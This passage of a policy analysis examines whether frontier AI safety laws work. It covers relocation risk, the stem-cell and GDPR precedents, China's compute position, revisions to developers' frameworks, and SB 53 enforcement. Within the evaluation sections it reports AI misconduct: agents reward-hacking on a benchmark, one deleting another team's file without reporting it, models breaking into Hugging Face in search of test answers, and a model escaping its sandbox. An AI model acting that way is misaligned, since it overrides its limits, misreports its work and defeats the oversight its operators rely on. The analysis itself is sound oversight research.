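| 0.85 | 37.5% | 23% | 13% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 9% | 5% | 2% |

Nobody has measured any of these risks, so we can't use the table to predict whether a particular law will work. It does show why departures undermine a weak rule more easily than a strong one. If 18% of the work leaves, total risk falls to 0.84 under the strong rule but rises to 1.05 under the weak one. A legislature that weakens a bill to stop companies from leaving may therefore do more harm than good, unless the weaker bill keeps much more of the work in place.

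"Leaves" has to cover more than relocation. If customers switch from a covered developer to an uncovered one, the uncovered developer can afford to build more, which has the same effect as if a company had relocated.

However, work often shrinks when it moves. A developer that loses its best chips and half its staff will build less. If departing work shrinks by a third, its risk falls from 1.5 to 1 per unit of the original work, and total risk then cannot exceed its level without the rules, no matter how much work leaves. Access to chips therefore matters a lot to the argument, because it affects how much the work shrinks.

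### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that developers who stay don't react to those who leave, but in a race they may. Jensen and colleagues found that when safety gets much harder as performance rises, bringing rivals closer in capability leads them to cut corners on safety. If pressure from uncovered rivals pushed the risk of covered work back up from 0.7 to 0.8, the break-even share would drop from 37.5% to 29%.

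Counting the companies that leave treats all work as equally dangerous. Suppose the leading developer has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe and four others have a 2% chance each. The total risk is about 14%, since small chances can be added with little error. Now suppose the rules cut the risk by 30% for the four that stay, but the leader leaves and its risk rises by half. The total becomes 9% plus four times 1.4%, or about 14.6%. Only one developer in five has left, but the total risk has grown because that developer accounted for 43% of the original risk. Officials should therefore weight each departure by the risk of the developer's work.

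The timing of a rule's effects also matters when nobody could recover from the catastrophe. A rule that raises risk for two years and lowers it for the next ten looks good on average, but the later reduction is no help if the catastrophe happens first. It is better for a rule to work at once and weaken slowly as developers find ways around it, which is roughly what happened when the United States restricted funding for stem-cell research.

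### Stem cells: finding other money

In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. If they also had federal grants for stem-cell work, they had to keep two physically separate laboratories.

To measure what happened to American research, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted how many later papers by American and foreign authors cited 16 important stem-cell papers and 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields grew out of breakthroughs in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cells. If Americans fell further behind in stem cells than in RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

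| Period | American stem-cell output, compared with the level expected from foreign output and RNA interference |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable. The 25 leading universities lost about 33% of their expected output over the period and recovered almost completely after 2003. Other American institutions lost about 46% and recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. Collaboration was another way around the limits, since the number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

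The size of the decline is open to dispute. Furman and colleagues accept that uncertainty about the policy may have discouraged scientists as much as the policy itself. They also tracked only work that builds on a fixed set of papers. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* counted publications in the whole field and found that the American share rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 31% in 2006–2008, while the American share of RNA interference papers fell from 47% to 34%. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, also found no drop in the American contribution. The field was very young in 1998–2001, so the starting share of 22% may be a poor baseline. Even so, the disagreement is a reason not to rely on the 59% figure.

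Whichever count is right, the restriction did not keep American scientists out of the field for long. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around a restriction most when the field is exciting, other money is available and they reject the reason for the rule. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions more fully than stem cell research did. Its leading companies already have the money, so they would not need three years to find donors. The third condition is less likely to hold, since many AI researchers agree that their work is dangerous.

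### Phone apps: leaving the market

The European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and applies to any company that handles Europeans' personal data, wherever the company is based. A developer can escape it only by giving up the product or its European users, not by moving.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. The apps that disappeared had few users. The fall in new apps was a greater loss, because nobody can tell beforehand which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. The remaining apps asked for less private information, though that trend had begun earlier.

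The law applies so widely that unaffected apps are hard to find, so the study has no clean comparison group. The finding on disappearing apps is weaker because Google was also removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store that year, and Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect. The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to other causes, because it was about as large on Apple's store as on Google's. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

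A safety law that drove away a third of covered AI work would barely pass the test if it cut risk to 0.7, and would fail badly if it cut risk only to 0.95. But a third of apps accounted for far less than a third of app use, and frontier AI has a handful of developers with large revenues instead of thousands with almost none. The study is more useful as a warning about the small companies that a badly drawn threshold might catch.

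### Threats to leave, and products held back

AI companies have threatened to leave regulated markets more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, but the governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. When California's narrower law took effect in 2026, OpenAI wrote a framework to comply with it. This is mild evidence that regulation won't drive companies away, but the law requires little that OpenAI wasn't already doing, and the company might respond differently to a stricter one.

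Some companies have held products back from the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text there, because it found European regulation unpredictable. Apple delayed its AI features there in 2024 and released them in 2025. Meta's main difficulty was with privacy law and Apple's was with competition law, so neither case shows how companies would respond to a safety framework.

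In both cases the companies kept developing the technology. Withholding a product from a market reduces the risk of misuse there, but a government should not count a withheld product as development that has stopped or moved.

### How far behind China is

The objection is most serious where a rival country could take the lead in frontier AI. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives an estimate of the computing power at the Chinese site mentioned earlier, one of the largest in the country. Cottier and Bye worked out the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then estimated which Huawei chips filled the buildings. They put its computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data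 centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

One site may not be representative, but the chip supply looks similar. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, limits its production. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Software is also a handicap, and in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

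Chinese developers can often rent computing power abroad. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China's remote access to foreign cloud computing equals about 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is 12 times the capacity of the Horinger site and almost as much as Colossus 2. Counting only data centres in China therefore makes its gap with the US look wider than it is. China also has plenty of electricity, which could help it catch up, according to Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (2026).

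The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, this is also a rough guide to how far open models trail the frontier. If a law keeps a dangerous ability out of American products, people may still be able to download a model with that ability in less than a year. That is enough time to patch software or tighten DNA screening if governments use it, but the law's protection is temporary.

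### What a delay costs in the race

A country with a lead of several months can also use some of that time for safety. Anthropic used a little of it in November, though it had said in August that it didn't need to slow down. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January at the earliest.

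In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that delaying an Anthropic training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company loses little of the progress that would go into later models. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even a one-week postponement would use up less than 3% of a nine-month lead over competitors.

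Some other measures would cause longer delays. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland's group projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, for a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Five months would be more than half of a nine-month lead, so the race argument is somewhat persuasive for this measure.

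The small estimate for Anthropic's delay suggests that a company can pause a training run without giving a rival a decisive lead. But a pause that hardly slows the race also adds little time. The value of the pause depends on what Anthropic does for security and alignment in those six weeks.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. If a few extra months of work would make the next generation of AI safe, the United States could take that time on its own without losing its lead. Lifland thinks safety will take many years, far longer than any American lead, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China. If China refused, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. He favors negotiation because he thinks the race argument is correct about unilateral rules in the long run.

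### Keeping work within reach

Tying a rule to market access removes most of the benefit of relocating, because leaving a large market costs a developer far more than most precautions do. Similar rules in several large markets would be harder to avoid than a rule in one. Such rules don't affect a developer that sells nothing in those markets, such as a military laboratory or a start-up funded by investors, and they do little to control open models once people have downloaded them.

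Export controls can reduce how much AI work is done by developers who move out of reach. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But controls that cover chips and leave out cloud services mostly change where the chips are located, because developers can still rent them remotely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "know your customer" scheme, in which cloud companies check who is renting, to enforce the rules it already has. Controls may also push China to build an independent supply chain sooner, which would make the controls less effective over time.

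Developers can also move risky work into unreleased models, which requires no new site, staff or customers. If a law covered only released models and cut their risk to 0.7, but 40% of the risky work moved to unreleased models with a risk of 1.5, total risk would be 1.02. Amodei's proposals would close much of this gap. Companies would assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, and the government could block internal training as well as releases. Lifland supports all of these proposals, though he expects bitter disputes over what to block because the science of measuring risk is so poor.

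Only an agreement between states can deal with a rival government that wants to race. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while still letting people use today's safe applications. Governments can act at home before there is a treaty. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts international coordination first in its ideal plan, but says it may be good to start with domestic regulation. A country that already inspects its own developers would have working methods to offer in negotiations, and its promises would be more believable.

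Neither side would trust the other, so Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of the agreement. The study of the Horinger site suggests how much outsiders can learn without permission. Satellite images can reveal a data centre and its cooling equipment, but the study's highest estimate of Horinger's computing power was almost four times its lowest. The images also can't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. To make limits on training verifiable, states would have to let inspectors in or accept monitoring of the chips themselves.

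## Testing whether developers' practice has changed

A developer that remains subject to a safety law may still work as it did before. To find out whether the law has changed developers' practice, a government has to compare what they do now with what they did earlier and with what they would probably have done without the law.

### What would count as success

| Sign of success | What to measure | What could mislead |
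|---|---|---|
| More frameworks | Share of covered developers that have published one | Companies may only write down what they already do |
| Stricter content | Risk domains, conditions for halting, rules for internal models | Another clause may let the company set the strict one aside |
| Earlier tests | Days between a model's first internal use and its danger tests | An early test can still be a weak one |
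| Changed decisions | Releases or training runs that a test result delayed, altered or stopped | Companies also delay models for commercial reasons |
| Fewer incidents | Incidents per thousand hours of monitored work | Better monitoring finds more incidents |

Changed decisions are the best evidence that practice has changed, because a safety framework is supposed to make a company act differently when a test shows danger. If a developer has run 50 rounds of tests and no result has delayed anything, its models may all be safe, or its thresholds may be too high to affect its decisions.

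Incident counts are the easiest measure to misread. Suppose a developer has 40 incidents a year and notices a quarter of them, so it reports 10. After a law passes, it has 30 incidents but notices 60% of them, so it reports 18. Reports have risen by 80% even though incidents have fallen by a quarter. A regulator could correct for this by staging harmless fake breaches to estimate how many incidents the developer notices. If the developer's monitors detect 12 out of 20, its detection rate is about 60%, and 18 reports imply roughly 30 real incidents.

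A published framework is, on its own, weak evidence that a developer's practice has changed. At least twelve companies had one before any American law required it, and OpenAI had one when its models broke into Hugging Face. Dated test results and records of who decided what are more useful, but companies hold most of them. Federal testing is also hard to follow from outside. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models.

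The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) provides at least a partial baseline. It compared danger tests at five American and three Chinese developers in November 2025, weeks before California's law took effect. It noted, for example, that Anthropic ran its final tests on the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released, but did not test for chemical risks. Somebody could repeat the comparison every year.

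### How the leading frameworks have changed

The three leading developers have rewritten their frameworks often. Anthropic alone had issued six versions by April 2026.

| Date | Framework | Added | Removed or loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, first version | Safeguards for each level of capability, and a promise to pause if they weren't ready | – |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Four risk categories, including persuasion | – |
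| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | Critical capability levels | – |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, 2.0 | More detailed thresholds | Six months between evaluations instead of three |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, second version | Security recommendations, and an approach to deceptive models | Says that adoption may depend on what other companies do |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Safeguards against misalignment, including during internal use | Persuasion as a tracked risk |
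| May 2025 | Anthropic, 2.2 | – | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, third version | Harmful manipulation | – |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, 3.0 | A safety roadmap, risk reports and some outside review | The promise to pause alone |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, separate legal framework | Harmful manipulation | – |

ARI gave no examples when it accused all three companies of walking back or working around their commitments. The companies' own documents supply some.

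Anthropic told Business Insider that it dropped its promise to pause because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, and that the company was responsible for this. A critic who replied to the LessWrong copy of the post said that Anthropic employees had spoken of revising the policy as they learned more, but never of following it only if rivals did the same. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its word. Whether or not it did, Anthropic is now free to continue development where it had said it would pause.

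OpenAI's record is more mixed. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that version 2 no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and that it let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the rewrite focused more sharply on the risks that matter most and strengthened the requirements for reducing them. The blog AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agreed that the new version was clearer and praised its attention to misalignment during internal use, but considered it barely a commitment because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

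The case against Google is weaker. Its 2025 wording about other companies may let it avoid its commitments, but that isn't evidence that Google has done so. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on the model, and explained that the release was experimental. One could call that working around a commitment to openness, though it is much less serious than dropping a promise to pause.

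The law has had some effect on these documents. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but a year later it included harmful manipulation in the framework it wrote to meet legal requirements, probably because the EU's code covers it. Google added the same risk to its framework in September 2025, a month after the EU's duties began, though the timing could be a coincidence.

However, both OpenAI and Anthropic now keep a legal compliance framework separate from their main voluntary policy. Anthropic published its compliance framework for California in December 2025, and dropped its promise to pause from its voluntary policy less than eight weeks after the state's law took effect. If a company promises more in its voluntary policy than in its compliance framework, California probably can't enforce the extra promise, although it could still act against the company for lying about it.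 A regulator that wants to know whether practice is improving should therefore read both documents and track which promises appear in only one.

### Alleged breaches and official responses

The first public accusation under California's SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman called the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

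OpenAI answered that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company's tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure it. The company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release.

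Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the way it settled the question is a problem for enforcement. If a company can interpret an unclear clause in its own favour on the day it releases a model, the duty to follow the framework binds it only where the wording is clear. The state could require developers to publish such interpretations in advance and treat them as changes to the framework.

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. By early December, California had not announced any fine or finding of a breach under SB 53.

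California has acted against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which does not tie the investigation to SB 53 in particular. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says Bonta was watching the industry's compliance with laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights. OpenAI also signed a binding agreement with him in 2025 to get its corporate restructuring approved. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. It works much like a funding condition, with state approval as the benefit,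 and may give Bonta a stronger case than SB 53 does.

Other states have no frontier law in force yet, but they are also pressing OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, describes a group of 15 states that want answers about the breach.

Bonta moved faster against xAI in January. He opened an investigation into sexual deepfakes made with its Grok model and, within the same week, demanded that the company stop them, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Anyone could see those images, and some may have been criminal. Evidence that a developer skipped a test, however, is inside the company, and officials need technical staff to understand it. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that in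 February Bonta was building a programme for this kind of work.

More evidence is due soon. From January 1, 2027, California's emergency services office must produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general one on whistleblowers' reports, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. Both will contain only anonymous totals. If the incident report gives a total of seven, readers won't know whether seven companies had one incident each or one company had all seven. The state could publish the number of companies involved without naming any.

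It may be too early to ask whether SB 53 has made AI safer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The report recommends that California build its capacity for outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or the emergency services office, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

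The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026. An investigation that began that day could easily still be running, so the lack of a long enforcement record is not evidence of either compliance or neglect.

### How much behaviour differs under similar rules

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, offers evidence that doesn't depend on developers' own reports. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to score well instead of doing the task properly. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using,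 and did not report it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance.

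All four developers are large enough for California's law to cover them, but it has not produced a common standard of behaviour. A company's framework does not explain the differences either, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The differences probably reflect how each team trained each model and how recently.

The ranking also depends on the test. Gemini 4 Neon cheats ten times as often as Astra. Attackers seeking help with chemical weapons succeed about four times as often per attempt against Neon as against Astra (5.7% vs. 1.4%). For biological weapons, they succeed only about twice as often (6.2% vs. 2.9%).

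Cheating matters to safety frameworks, which are meant to prevent disasters, because it can lead to worse behavior. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. InternetUA also cites an Anthropic study from August, which found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

The tracker can't show whether any law worked. No law sets a limit on cheating, and developers have a commercial reason to reduce it because customers dislike agents that cheat. Gray Swan also tests released models, while some of the greatest risks come from unreleased ones. Gray Swan could learn more by running the same private scenarios on models from 2025 and checking whether cheating fell faster after January 2026, and whether it fell faster at covered developers than at others.

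### Why OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down

The pauses of 2026 are the most visible changes in developers' practice so far. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model and was slowing work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later it announced a wider slowdown, which *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked to the model that had escaped its sandbox. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

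New procedures followed in November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. If OpenAI follows these procedures, its practice has changed a great deal in four months.

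OpenAI attributed the August slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and to Astra's early results under OpenAI's own framework, rather than to the European Commission's enforcement powers, which had taken effect on August 2, five days before OpenAI's first announcement. This is good evidence that a voluntary framework can influence a company's decisions, at least after an alarming accident.

OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes resignations and public warnings from former researchers. It also reports that Astra was so popular that OpenAI ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training frees chips for paying customers, so in September OpenAI may have had both safety and commercial reasons to pause. California's investigation had also begun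 by then. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed, and OpenAI's executives may not know either.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November was also the company's own decision, and no state or European rule required it. The government directly delayed some releases in June. Besides restricting Anthropic's models, it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to ARI. Those delays resulted from official pressure, not from any law that requires safety frameworks.

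### Separating the effect of a law

Comparing covered developers with uncovered ones can remove the effects of some of these other causes. Suppose covered developers used to test a new model 40 days after first using it internally, and now test it after 10. Over the same period, uncovered developers have gone from 40 days to 25, perhaps because the Hugging Face breach alarmed them too. Subtracting their 15-day reduction from the covered developers' 30-day reduction gives an estimated effect of 15 days for the law. That estimate will be too low if uncovered developers copied the covered ones, and too high if the breach alarmed covered developers more.

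California's law allows a comparison of this kind because only large developers must adopt a framework, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. A company whose revenue grows from $400 million to $600 million crosses the law's $500 million threshold and gains that duty without changing much else. If such companies tighten their testing in the months around the crossing, the law is a likely reason. But few companies will cross the threshold in any one year, so researchers would have to collect cases over a long period.

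The small number of developers limits every method. For example, the Future of Life Institute's comparison includes eight companies, and we assume here that California's law covers the five American ones and none of the three Chinese ones. If all five American companies and no Chinese company adopted a new test, the probability of that pattern arising by chance would be 1 in 56. If four American companies and one Chinese company adopted it, a pattern at least as suggestive of an effect from the law would arise by chance 29% of the time. Even the first result could have another cause, since American and Chinese companies differ in many ways besides the law.

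Researchers can also compare developers' practice before and after a law takes effect. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers will then have a legal duty to undergo annual audits for the first time in the United States. Companies will prepare in advance, so measuring the effect of audits requires recording now how developers test their models. Researchers can also look for changes that match a duty found in only one law, as OpenAI's decision to treat harmful manipulation as a risk again matches the EU's code.

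Regulators can better judge whether practice has changed by asking for the records of particular decisions. The most convincing case would be a developer that delayed a profitable model because an audit found a missing test, when it had plenty of computing power and had not had a recent accident. None of the pauses in 2026 met all of these conditions.
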